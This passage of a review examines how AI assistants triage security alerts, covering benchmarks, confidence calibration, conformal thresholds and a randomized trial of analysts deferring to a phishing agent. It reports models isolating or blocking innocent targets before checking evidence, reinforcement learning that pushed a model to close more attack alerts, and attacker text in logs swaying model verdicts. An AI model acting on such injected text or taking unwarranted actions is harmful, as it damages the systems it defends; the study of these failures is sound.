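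Better alerts helped more than any rule about closing them. In one simulated world, Gemini 4 passed 37% of attacks to analysts when it triaged alerts from simple detection software, and 67% when the software linked signals from related people and machines. Both setups produced 3.3 false alarms a day. But the better software depended on rules tuned to known attacks, and the complete pipeline found 88% of attacks of the types those rules covered and 17% of other attacks. The simulated company also suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real organisation of 200 people would, so these figures are better for comparing designs than for predicting results in a SOC.

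### Acting on the wrong target

*OpenSec* (Barnes, January 2026) tested what models do when they can act on systems. Each episode simulates an attack in which the attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen passwords and tries to steal data. The model reads logs, alerts and emails, and can isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. The model has 15 steps per episode, and the attack continues unless the model stops it. Four models each played 40 episodes.

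| Model | Episodes in which it acted | Episodes with a wrong action | Wrong actions among episodes in which it acted | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also acted against innocent targets, with a little over four wrong actions for every ten right ones. They took between 46% and 62% of their actions before looking at trustworthy evidence about the target. Barnes and Canale both found that text attackers write into logs, emails and other records can also sway a model's verdicts and actions.

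Barnes describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partially calibrated because it had the lowest share of episodes with a wrong action, but it had this low share mostly because it acted less often. When it acted, it hit a wrong target about as often as DeepSeek 3.2 did. Every episode contained a real attack, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes. The scoring does not penalize a model for letting an attack continue.

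*OpenSec* uses "calibration" to mean restraint in acting, and it does not compare models' stated probabilities with outcomes. A model can show restraint without giving accurate probabilities, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose cutting off a healthy payroll server does nine times as much harm as leaving an attacked one connected for another hour. A model should then wait until the probability of an attack exceeds 90%. Cutting off the server at 60% would be reckless, even if 60% of the alerts given that probability turn out to be attacks. A model that never touches a server shows complete restraint, even if it gives every alert a 99% probability of attack and its estimates are therefore useless. A SOC that lets an assistant act needs to test both its restraint and the accuracy of its probabilities.

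### Near-perfect scores with supplied evidence

Some tests give much better results than ALERT-BENCH. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 135 network alerts as part of the SIABench benchmark. GPT-5 caught 52 of the 55 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 80 benign alerts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 54 and raised seven false alarms. The small model GPT-4o-mini did much worse, with 34 false alarms.

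The task was easier in several ways. Each alert came with a recording of about 10,000 packets of surrounding network traffic, so the model did not have to work out which system to search or when to stop. The attacks included floods of traffic, password guessing and the Mirai botnet, which tend to be easy to spot in such a recording. For 100 of the alerts, the original data kept benign and malicious traffic in separate files. A model could do well on those by noticing that a file contained an attack, without connecting the attack to the alert.

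GPT-5 is also a newer model than GPT-4.1, so the difference between the two benchmarks is not all due to the task. SIABench allows a better comparison because it also has 25 longer investigations, with 229 questions such as how an attacker got in and which files they took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly in 8 of the 25, and GPT-5 in 5. Both got about 80% of the answers right on average, but in a long investigation one early mistake often makes later answers wrong.

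The sample of attacks is also small. Three misses in 55 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 2% to 15%. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes an extreme example, a test on six invented alerts. A language model got all six right and a set of fixed rules missed one attack, so the model's entire advantage was one alert. The rules had a recall of 75%, which means there were four attacks. An assistant that misses a quarter of all attacks would catch all four about 32% of the time.

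*Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 178 alerts from a laboratory network. The models saw only the alert, with no examples and no way to look anything up. GPT-4o missed 6 of the 104 attacks but flagged 52 of the 74 benign alerts. Its successor, GPT-4.1, flagged only 22 benign alerts but missed 31 attacks. A SOC that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and kept the same instructions could get fewer false alarms but miss about five times as many attacks. A simple classifier trained on the labelled alerts had a higher F1 score than any of the language models.

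The main results side by side show how much the errors vary:

| What the assistant had to work with | Model | Attack alerts missed | Benign alerts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert alone | GPT-4o | 6 of 104 | 52 of 74 |
| The alert alone | GPT-4.1 | 31 of 104 | 22 of 74 |
| The alert and a traffic recording | GPT-5 | 3 of 55 | 0 of 80 |
| The alert and a traffic recording | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 55 | 7 of 80 |
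| The alert and up to 25 related events | Gemini 4 | 21 of 59 | 5 of 49 |
| The alert and SIEM searches (Direct-Prompt) | GPT-4.1 | 91 of 225 | 1 of 1,022 |
| The alert and SIEM searches (AIDA) | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 225 | 12 of 1,022 |

The tests used different alerts, so the table cannot be used to rank the models. In the table, GPT-4.1 missed between 3% and 40% of attack alerts, depending on the alerts and how the assistant worked. A miss rate therefore applies to a whole system on a particular queue, and a SOC cannot infer it from the model alone.

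Models can also do poorly when they are given the evidence. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system logs for staged attacks and for ordinary work such as installing software. The models often mistook ordinary work for an attack, especially when it involved unusual file names or a lot of activity. This is the opposite of the main error in ALERT-BENCH. The difference may arise because a model can nearly always find something odd in thousands of log lines, whereas searches that return nothing give it no evidence of an attack.

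Anand and colleagues also found that changing the prompt could improve one model's results and worsen another's on the same task, and that larger models did not always do better than smaller ones. They advise against using such benchmarks to rank models without trying several designs for each. A SOC would therefore need to repeat its own tests whenever it changes the model or the prompt, even if the new model scores higher elsewhere.

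### Newer models on harder tasks

Canale's experiments with Gemini 4 are the most recent of these triage tests. Other 2026 tests of newer models involve harder work than triage. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, April 2026) tested whether models could find the exact times of malicious events in raw Windows logs, without any alert. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 46%, which was below the pass mark of 50%. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 also failed. Kumar runs Simbian, which sells AI tools to security teams and so has an interest in showing that general-purpose models are not enough.

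These scores are weak evidence of how well assistants triage alerts, because an alert already gives the assistant a rough place and time to search. They do suggest that models much newer than GPT-4.1 still have difficulty finding the relevant evidence.

*SecRespond* (July 2026) tests AI models on the work that follows a break-in. In a case based on a flaw in the Log4j software, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 both got full marks for detection at all eight checkpoints. Opus 4.7 scored at least 1.67 out of 2 for planning at every checkpoint, while Opus 4.6 scored as low as 0.33. As in Barnes's episodes, a model could recognise the attack and still be unreliable about what to do next.

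## Experiments on producing and training calibrated confidence

Most tests of triage assistants score only the verdict, but a SOC that closes alerts automatically also needs a probability that the verdict is right. That number can come from four places:

- Stated confidence: the assistant writes a number beside its verdict, such as "benign, 95%". This works with any model, but the number is just more generated text, and it need not match the model's past accuracy.
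- Token probabilities: a language model writes in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next one. If the verdict is a single word, the probability of that word can serve as the confidence. Some companies do not reveal these probabilities.
- Agreement: the SOC runs the same investigation ten times, and if eight runs end in "benign", the confidence is 80%. This costs ten investigations, and a model that misreads a log the same way every time will be unanimous and wrong.
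- A trained calibrator: this separate model learns from past verdicts with known outcomes, so it needs many labelled alerts.

### Temperature and Platt scaling

A SOC that has alerts with known outcomes can correct any of these numbers with a simple formula. It starts by converting the raw probability of an attack, p, to log-odds:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 2.94, and 5% becomes −2.94. Temperature scaling divides z by a single number, T, and converts the result back to a probability:

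corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

If T is 2, 95% confidence becomes 81%, whether the verdict is "malicious" or "benign". To find T, the SOC tries different values on alerts that weren't used to train the assistant and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. It then applies that T to new alerts.

Platt scaling fits two numbers in the same way:

corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

Here a is equivalent to 1/T in temperature scaling, and b shifts the prediction for every alert towards "attack" or towards "benign". An assistant that overestimates the risk of every alert needs a negative b, which temperature scaling does not include. Elkan's correction for a new base rate also changes b, adding 1.65 when moving from a queue with 1% attacks to one with 5%.

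Neither method changes the order of the alerts (as long as a is positive), so neither improves discrimination. If an assistant gives 90% confidence to a hundred verdicts and only seventy are right, scaling can lower the stated confidence to 70%, but it cannot separate the thirty wrong verdicts from the rest.

### A comparison on code security

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) compared several ways of getting a confidence number from a model, using a coding task rather than triage. Three models wrote short Python programs and then estimated whether their own code was secure. The researchers ran 36,000 programs through tests that included attempted attacks.

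Stated confidence was far too high, with an average ECE of 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Token probabilities were worse calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.80 for the two models that had them available. The token-probability result may not carry over to triage, because the token probabilities of a whole program mostly reflect how predictable its text is, while the probability of a one-word verdict is more relevant to whether the verdict is right.

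The "sampling-based consistency" method had an ECE of almost zero, but only because Siddiq and colleagues had each model write 20 programs per task and used the share that passed the tests as the confidence. A SOC could do the same only if it already knew which alerts were attacks. It could instead use agreement among repeated judgements, but the study did not measure that.

The models also had to list possible weaknesses before giving a confidence number. As the randomness of the models' output increased, the ECE for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.55 to about 0.07. At the highest setting, however, only 12.2% of the programs were secure and the Brier score was 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.11 that answering "12%" every time would have scored. The model had therefore become less confident without becoming useful at telling secure programs from insecure ones.

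Part of the measured overconfidence probably comes from a mismatch between the question and the scoring. The prompt told the models to assume that the code worked, but the scoring counted broken code as insecure, and only 36% of GPT-4o-mini's programs worked. When the researchers scored only working programs, the ECE for GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence fell from 0.46 to 0.29. A SOC would make the same mistake if it asked an assistant whether an alert was malicious but scored the answer by whether an analyst had escalated the alert.

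The researchers fitted calibrators on 50 programming tasks and tested them on 50 others, so that near-copies of one program could not appear in both sets. Alerts need a similar precaution. If a SOC had split the 1,101 alerts from the supercomputing centre's database server between training and test data, a calibrator could have scored well just by recognising that one attack.

### Confidence from past incidents

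*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to build a separate confidence estimator, which would help cloud engineers decide whether to believe a language model's explanation of an outage. GPT-4 found the right cause in 43.4% of incidents, and its wrong explanations often looked just as plausible. The researchers could not rescale GPT-4's token probabilities because OpenAI did not reveal them at the time.

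Zhang and colleagues give a second model similar past incidents. The model first rates how well those incidents equip it to judge the new one, then rates the proposed cause. A final step combines the two ratings into one confidence score. The first rating resembles analytic confidence and the second resembles likelihood. They report well-calibrated results, but they tested the method on outages and used models that are now old. Past incidents could be just as useful in security triage, because they may show that a strange-looking activity is normal for that organisation.

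### How CrowdStrike trained its system

The CrowdStrike experiment, published in July 2026, is the largest of this kind on real security alerts. Khanna and colleagues used 388,336 alerts from eight weeks for training, 59,162 from the next two weeks to choose settings (validation), and 42,686 from the following week for the final test. Human analysts had labelled all the alerts. The classifier and the calibrator both started from Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, an open model from Nvidia.

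The researchers started by improving the prompt. A hand-written version got 62.0% of the validation alerts right. An automated prompt search raised this to 87.5%, but the resulting prompt relied on rigid rules, such as calling every file above a certain prevalence benign. The researchers thought such rules would produce useless explanations and make confidence harder to estimate, so they had another model give rigid prompts lower scores. The search then selected a prompt that got 72.0% right.

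The researchers then ran 25 rounds of self-training. The classifier wrote its reasoning and a label for each alert, and the researchers trained it on the attempts that reached the right label. For alerts it got wrong, they gave the original model the correct label and asked it to write a justification. A larger model removed justifications that revealed the original model had been given the label. Validation accuracy rose to 81.7%.

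The third stage was reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The classifier wrote 16 answers to each alert, and each answer received a reward of 1 for a correct label in the right format and 0 otherwise. Validation accuracy reached 87.7%, barely above the discarded prompt's 87.5%. The paper does not report how that prompt performed in the test week, so it is unclear how much the training improved accuracy.

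| Classifier on the test data | Accuracy | Benign precision, high confidence | Benign recall, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised prompt only | 66.1% | 88.7% | 39.2% |
| With self-training | 76.0% | 90.8% | 52.2% |
| With reinforcement learning | 81.7% | 92.1% | 61.6% |
| With both | 82.6% | 90.8% | 64.8% |

Each row has its own trained calibrator. The target for benign precision was 98%, and all four systems missed it.

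### Why the classifier needed a calibrator

The classifier reasons in writing before it gives a label. By the time it reaches the label it has already written something like "thus output malicious", so the word "malicious" is almost certain to come next, whether or not the reasoning is sound. The doubt lies in which line of reasoning the model happens to write. Suppose it would reason its way to "benign" in seven runs out of ten. Its overall probability of answering "benign" is then

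0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 70%

but a single run that ends in "benign" shows a token probability of 99.9%. Repeating the run would recover the 70%, but it would not expose mistakes that the model makes every time. After self-training, the classifier was wrong in all eight runs on 5.4% of a sample of 2,048 validation alerts.

The calibrator reads the alert, the reasoning and the label, and answers with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". It writes no reasoning first, so the probabilities of those two words still carry information:

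confidence = P("correct") / (P("correct") + P("incorrect"))

To train it, Khanna and colleagues ran the classifier four times on every training alert and marked each verdict right or wrong. They then ranked the benign verdicts on the validation data from most to least confident and worked down the list as long as at least 98% of the verdicts so far were right. They used the confidence level where they stopped as the threshold for closing alerts automatically.

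The calibrator's number may not be a true probability. The researchers balanced its training data "50/50 by class", which probably means that half of the verdicts in it were wrong, while the classifier is wrong only about one time in six. If so, the calibrator's number is too low, and a stated 80% should be about 95% by Elkan's formula. The closing rule is unaffected because it needs only a good ranking and a suitable threshold. But the paper reports neither an ECE nor a Brier score, so there is no evidence that verdicts given 99% are right 99% of the time.

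When the same model was used as a judge without training, nearly all its confidence scores were close to 0.731, the probability that corresponds to log-odds of 1. Right and wrong verdicts had almost the same score, so no threshold could select a group of benign verdicts that were 98% right, and recall at high confidence was zero. Temperature scaling would only have moved all the scores together to another value. A trained calibrator raised benign recall to 39.2%, even when the classifier had no training beyond the optimised prompt. This is strong evidence that Nemotron needed training to judge verdicts, but a more capable model might do better without it.

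### Testing the headline result

The paper's main claim is that the system closes 64.8% of benign alerts at high confidence, compared with 21.8% for a simpler baseline. The baseline is the same Nemotron model trained to give a label without reasoning, so its token probability can serve as its confidence.

The two figures are not comparable, because the systems made errors at different rates. The new system's benign precision fell from 98.0% on the validation data to 90.8% on the test data, so about 92 of every 1,000 automatic closures were wrong instead of 20. The baseline's precision was 98.3%, or 17 wrong closures per 1,000. The medium-confidence results allow a fairer comparison:

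| System on the test data | Confidence | Benign precision | Benign recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | High | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Label only | Medium | 89.2% | 75.6% |
| Reasoning and calibrator | High | 90.8% | 64.8% |
| Reasoning and calibrator | Medium | 87.2% | 74.0% |

At medium confidence the baseline was better on both measures. It also closed far more benign alerts than the new system did at high confidence, with only slightly lower precision, so these results don't show that reasoning and a calibrator improve automatic closure. The gain for malicious verdicts is more convincing. At high confidence the new system found 53.0% of the malicious alerts with 98.9% precision, compared with 34.7% and 98.3% for the baseline.

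A SOC might still accept more errors in exchange for less work. For every 1,000 benign alerts in the queue, the new system at high confidence closes 648 of them, along with 66 attacks. The baseline closes 218 benign alerts and four attacks. The new system therefore leaves 492 fewer alerts to review but closes 62 more attacks, so it is the better choice only if the SOC considers a missed attack less bad than about eight extra reviews.

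Khanna and colleagues attribute the lost precision to a 4.4-point fall in the classifier's accuracy between the two periods. The test week seems to have been harder, since even the optimised prompt without further training dropped from 72.0% to 66.1%. But the researchers also chose the calibrator's version and threshold on the same validation alerts, which inflates the validation results. And the calibrator learned from verdicts on alerts the classifier had already trained on, where the classifier's mistakes may have differed from those it makes on new alerts.

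Average precision was also a weak target in the validation data. Relaxing the target from 98% to 95% closed about 72 more alerts for every 1,000 benign alerts, and 28 of those 72 were attacks.

Two features of the data make the results hard to apply to another SOC. The published figures imply that about 60% of the test alerts were malicious. If only 1% were, the same error rates would mean that more than 99.9% of the alerts labeled benign were benign, but the system would still close about 4% of the malicious alerts. Some alerts also came with a note from CrowdStrike's threat hunters, so a human expert had already done part of the triage.

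The paper also compares the trained classifier with general models on 1,000 test alerts. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate general model, at 66.6%, just ahead of untrained Nemotron at 65.8%. Claude Opus 4.6's malicious verdicts were right 96.3% of the time, but it found only 47.0% of the malicious alerts, and barely half of its benign verdicts were right. The trained classifier did much better, with 82.6% accuracy on the full test set, but it had learned from this SOC's labels and the general models had not. The comparison shows how valuable those labels are, but not whether a larger model with the same training would do even better.

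### A reward that favoured closing alerts

Canale also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,208 alerts from the simulated company. It first learned to imitate correct answers (supervised training) and then went through reinforcement learning with these rewards for its verdict:

| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If it is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
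| Benign | −1 | +1 |

Smaller rewards for citing the right events do not affect the argument. If the probability of an attack is p, a benign verdict earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and "needs review" earns 0.5p. Closing the alert pays better when

1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4

A malicious verdict earns 1.5p − 0.5, which is more than "needs review" earns once p exceeds 50%. "Needs review" is therefore the best answer only when p is between 40% and 50%. Under the closing rule, a 40% threshold implies that a missed attack is only 2.5 times as bad as a review.

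To see how the model handled unfamiliar attacks, Canale left some attack types out of its training:

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | New-type attack alerts closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass | 10.6% | 36.1% | 89.3% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2.4% | 13.3% | 88.7% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 13.5–33.5% | 43.4–85.5% | 94.3–98.7% |

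When some attack types were left out of the training data, every run of reinforcement learning made the model close more alerts of all kinds, while a second pass of supervised training made it much safer. The test of unfamiliar attacks is narrow, because 56 of the 83 alerts of new types involved the same behaviour, using emergency access when there was no emergency. In a separate run with every attack type in the training data, reinforcement learning reduced the share of attack alerts the model closed from 26.9% to 15.6%.

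The 40% threshold is a plausible explanation for the extra closures, but Canale could not confirm it. Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5 lowers the threshold to about 15%. With the higher penalty, closures of new-type attacks fell from 56.6% to 43.4% in one pair of runs but rose slightly in another, from 67.5% to 69.9%.

The training method weakens the effect of the penalty because it compares eight answers to the same alert and rescales their rewards to a common spread. If one answer closes an attack and seven ask for a review, the closure gets a rescaled score of −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 or 5. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that alert. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of answers in each run contributed to training. A SOC that wanted a 2% threshold would need a penalty of 48.5, and the rescaling would weaken its effect too.

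The model stated 90% confidence in every answer because it learned to copy the number 0.9 from the supervised examples, which all contained it. The later rewards did not depend on the stated confidence. Canale recommends leaving stated confidence out of the training examples and calibrating the probability of the verdict token on separate alerts, but did not test this. This approach might work better here than with CrowdStrike's classifier, because this model gives its verdict before its explanation.

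### Rewarding the stated probability

Reinforcement learning can also score the confidence number itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a correct answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

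p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is largest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right, and it is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. With the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get a perfect score. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss would again favor deliberately wrong answers in some cases, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong one.

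Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both paragraphs from many of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets, including ones on mathematics and science.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | ECE, other questions |
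|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, plus a trained calibrator | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. After training on mathematics problems, the model trained with the new reward and a separate calibrator both had an ECE of 0.10, but the calibrator was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.67.

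Token probabilities after written reasoning were badly overconfident here too, with an ECE of 0.36 on the similar questions. But their AUC of 0.72 was the highest of any method on those questions, so rescaling might have made them useful. Their AUC on mathematics was 0.52, little better than guessing.

None of these questions came from security, and the reward gives models little incentive to be precise at the probabilities that matter in triage. If a benign verdict has a 98% chance of being right and the model states 100%, its expected reward is only 0.02² = 0.0004 lower than if it had stated 98%. The model therefore has little reason to report a 2% risk, even when the threshold for closing is exactly 2%. The scores that Flores and colleagues designed for a limited range of thresholds might be a better basis for a triage reward.

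Later work has refined these rewards. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models can exploit badly designed rewards, which reduces accuracy most on harder questions. The shape of the reward can also bias a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

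Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary if the SOC knows the right label for every training alert, because it can then train the model directly on the Brier score. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a related reward that, on average, changes the model in the same direction as this direct training. The paper reserves reinforcement learning for cases where only the outcome of the chosen action is visible. Triage often provides even less information, because closing an alert may not reveal whether it was an attack.

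### Conformal methods

Conformal methods leave the model's probabilities alone and choose a threshold that limits how often the system acts wrongly. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, applies one to security alerts. With a 2% error limit and 999 labelled alerts, it works like this:

1. For each labelled alert, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label.
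2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the 980th as the threshold.
3. For a new alert, keep every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.
4. If exactly one label remains, act on it. Otherwise, send the alert to an analyst.

The right label stays on the list at least 98% of the time, so the system acts wrongly on at most 2% of alerts on average. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor.

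However, the 2% is a share of all alerts, not of the alerts the system closes. If the system closes 400 of 10,000 alerts, half of those 400 could be attacks and it would still meet the limit. Li points out that a system can also meet the limit by never acting. When attacks are rare, an assistant that calls every alert benign would meet it too.

Li therefore adds a minimum share of alerts that the system must handle. If the system acts on at least half of all alerts, and acts wrongly on no more than 2% of all alerts, at most 4% of its actions are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) directly limits the error rate among the answers that the system accepts, which is the figure a SOC needs for automatic closure.

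Li tested the system with six language models, three public datasets and four error limits. The error rate stayed within the limit in 90.3% of cases, and the system handled an average of 83.4% of alerts correctly without a human. But the models only had to choose among four attack techniques for alerts already known to be attacks, so the results don't show how safely they would close benign alerts.

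Guarantees are also harder to maintain when an assistant takes several steps. If each of five steps has at most a 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 10%. Keeping the total to 2% could require a limit of 0.4% per step, so the assistant would have to escalate more often. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, looks for tighter ways to combine the error limits across steps, because needless escalations use up the time that automation should save. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that some guarantees are impossible unless the system declines to answer a minimum share of cases.

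All of these methods assume that new alerts are statistically interchangeable with the labelled ones. CrowdStrike's threshold relied on a similar assumption, and its error rate among automatic closures rose from 2% to 9% in the test that followed. A conformal threshold fitted to the same two weeks of validation data would have had no guarantee in the third week.

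## Controlled experiments with analysts

Closing thresholds and conformal methods both pass doubtful alerts to a person and rely on that person to catch the assistant's mistakes. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested whether people do catch them, using 167 professional security analysts. The agent in the trial is a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported as phishing, and Bono works for Microsoft.

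### Microsoft's phishing trial

The emails came from Microsoft employees who had reported them as suspicious. Expert graders found 11 attacks among the 93 emails in the collection. Each analyst worked through a queue of 25 and called each email malicious or not malicious. Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random:

- Control (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no AI.
- Aware (56 analysts) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it had called malicious at the front of the queue.
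- Blind (59 analysts) had the same order as the Aware group but did not know that an agent had sorted the queue.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono added some. To create a wrong benign verdict, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a real attack to benign and attached the explanation for a harmless email. For example, an attack that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

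Each queue held five attacks and 20 harmless emails, and the agent misclassified one of each. Its malicious verdicts were therefore right 80% of the time and its benign verdicts 95% of the time. Bono told the Aware group these two figures, but individual emails had no confidence levels.

| Agent's verdict | Actual email | Control called it malicious | Aware called it malicious | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
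| Malicious | Attack | 82% | 88% | 0.37 |
| Malicious | Harmless | 48% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Benign | Harmless | 35% | 14% | 0.009 |
| Benign | Attack | 83% | 54% | 0.001 |

The Control group saw no verdicts, so its column shows how analysts judged the same kinds of email unaided. Wrong benign verdicts led analysts to miss more attacks. The Aware group missed 46% of the attacks wrongly labelled benign, compared with 17% in the Control group. Correct benign verdicts reduced false alarms on harmless emails from 35% to 14%.

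Analysts were not significantly more likely to accept wrong malicious verdicts. Bono also found that the Aware group spent longer on each attack, 2.8 minutes instead of 1.9, and concluded that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but that is too short to open and judge an email.) The evidence on wrong malicious verdicts is thin because each analyst saw only one, and a true increase of 20 percentage points would also fit the data.

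### What deference saved and cost

Consider the 20 emails in each queue that the agent called benign, of which 19 were harmless. At the Control group's rates, an analyst raises 0.35 × 19 = 6.65 false alarms and misses 0.17 attacks. At the Aware group's rates, the analyst raises 0.14 × 19 = 2.66 false alarms and misses 0.46 attacks. Deference therefore avoids about four false alarms and adds 0.29 missed attacks. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs A, it pays only when

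0.29M < 3.99A, or M < 13.8A

So deference was worthwhile only if a miss was less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. In the trial it was four times as bad, because analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. Under that scoring, the Aware analysts were right to defer, but they would have scored even higher by closing all 20 emails unread.

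| Handling of the 20 emails | False alarms | Missed attacks | Total cost if a miss equals 4 false alarms | Total cost if a miss equals 50 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group's rates | 6.65 | 0.17 | 7.3 | 15.2 |
| Aware group's rates | 2.66 | 0.46 | 4.5 | 25.7 |
| Close all unread | 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 50.0 |

Pay also depended on speed, which gave analysts another reason to accept a verdict and move on. Analysts who would be held responsible for a missed attack might defer less.

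The break-even point depends on how often benign verdicts are wrong. If one in 100 were wrong instead of one in 20, and analysts behaved the same way, deference would avoid about 21 false alarms for the same 0.29 misses. Deference would then be worthwhile as long as a miss was less than about 72 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### A change in willingness or in ability

The extra misses could mean that the verdicts made analysts worse at telling attacks from harmless emails, or only that they made analysts less willing to say "malicious". Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that every email arouses some amount of suspicion, that attacks arouse more on average, and that the analyst says "malicious" when suspicion passes a cut-off called the criterion. If H is the share of attacks called malicious and F is the share of harmless emails called malicious, then

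d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The value d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination, and guessing gives zero. The value c measures the criterion, and a higher c means more reluctance to say "malicious". Bono does not report either measure, but the published rates are enough to calculate them:

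| Agent's verdict | Group | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Control | 1.34 | −0.28 |
| Benign | Aware | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Malicious | Control | 0.97 | −0.43 |
| Malicious | Aware | 1.07 | −0.64 |

The Aware group's discrimination was slightly lower on emails with a benign verdict, but the difference is well within chance. The criterion shifted much more. The analysts could apparently still tell attacks from harmless emails, but they needed more suspicion before contradicting the agent.

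Some of that shift was sensible, because attacks made up 20% of the whole queue but only 5% of the emails with a benign verdict. An analyst who believed the accuracy figures should therefore have demanded stronger evidence before calling one of those emails an attack. Whether the analysts shifted too far depends on how harmful a missed attack is.

The order of the emails may also have contributed. The Aware group saw the misjudged attack among 19 harmless emails, after the recognised attacks, while the Control group saw it at a random point. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate would show how much the order mattered. But Bono compares miss rates for this attack only between the Aware and Control groups.

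### Whether anyone should read the benign verdicts

Microsoft's product already closes emails that the agent classifies as benign, and Bono concludes that it should. Analysts usually agree with benign verdicts, so Bono thinks reviewing them takes time and adds little protection.

If the agent is as accurate as it was on the original 93 emails and the SOC closes the emails the agent labels benign, analysts find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the Control group. With the planted errors and a 20% attack rate, they find 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from skipping the closed emails, and the rest comes from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

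The same data can also be read as showing that human review fails where it is most needed. Reviewing a benign verdict helps only when the agent has missed an attack, and on those emails the verdict made analysts much less effective. This is a reason to improve the review, but not necessarily to abolish it. The Aware analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had called benign, and closing those emails without review would miss them all.

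The review also took fairly little time. At 1.8 minutes per email, reading 20 benign verdicts takes about 36 minutes, which works out to 67 minutes and five false alarms for each attack caught. About 12% of the emails in Microsoft's own sample were attacks. At that rate, with 80% precision and recall, about one benign verdict in 37 would be wrong, and each attack caught would take about two hours and nine false alarms. A SOC that considers a missed attack equivalent to fifty hours of work should still do the review, even if every false alarm adds another hour.

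Closing benign verdicts may also have lowered recall. Recall was 70% with the planted errors and 79% in the Control group, though adjusting for experience narrows the gap to four points. Bono reports no significant difference, but the trial was too small to establish whether recall stayed within about three points of manual work, which was one of its questions.

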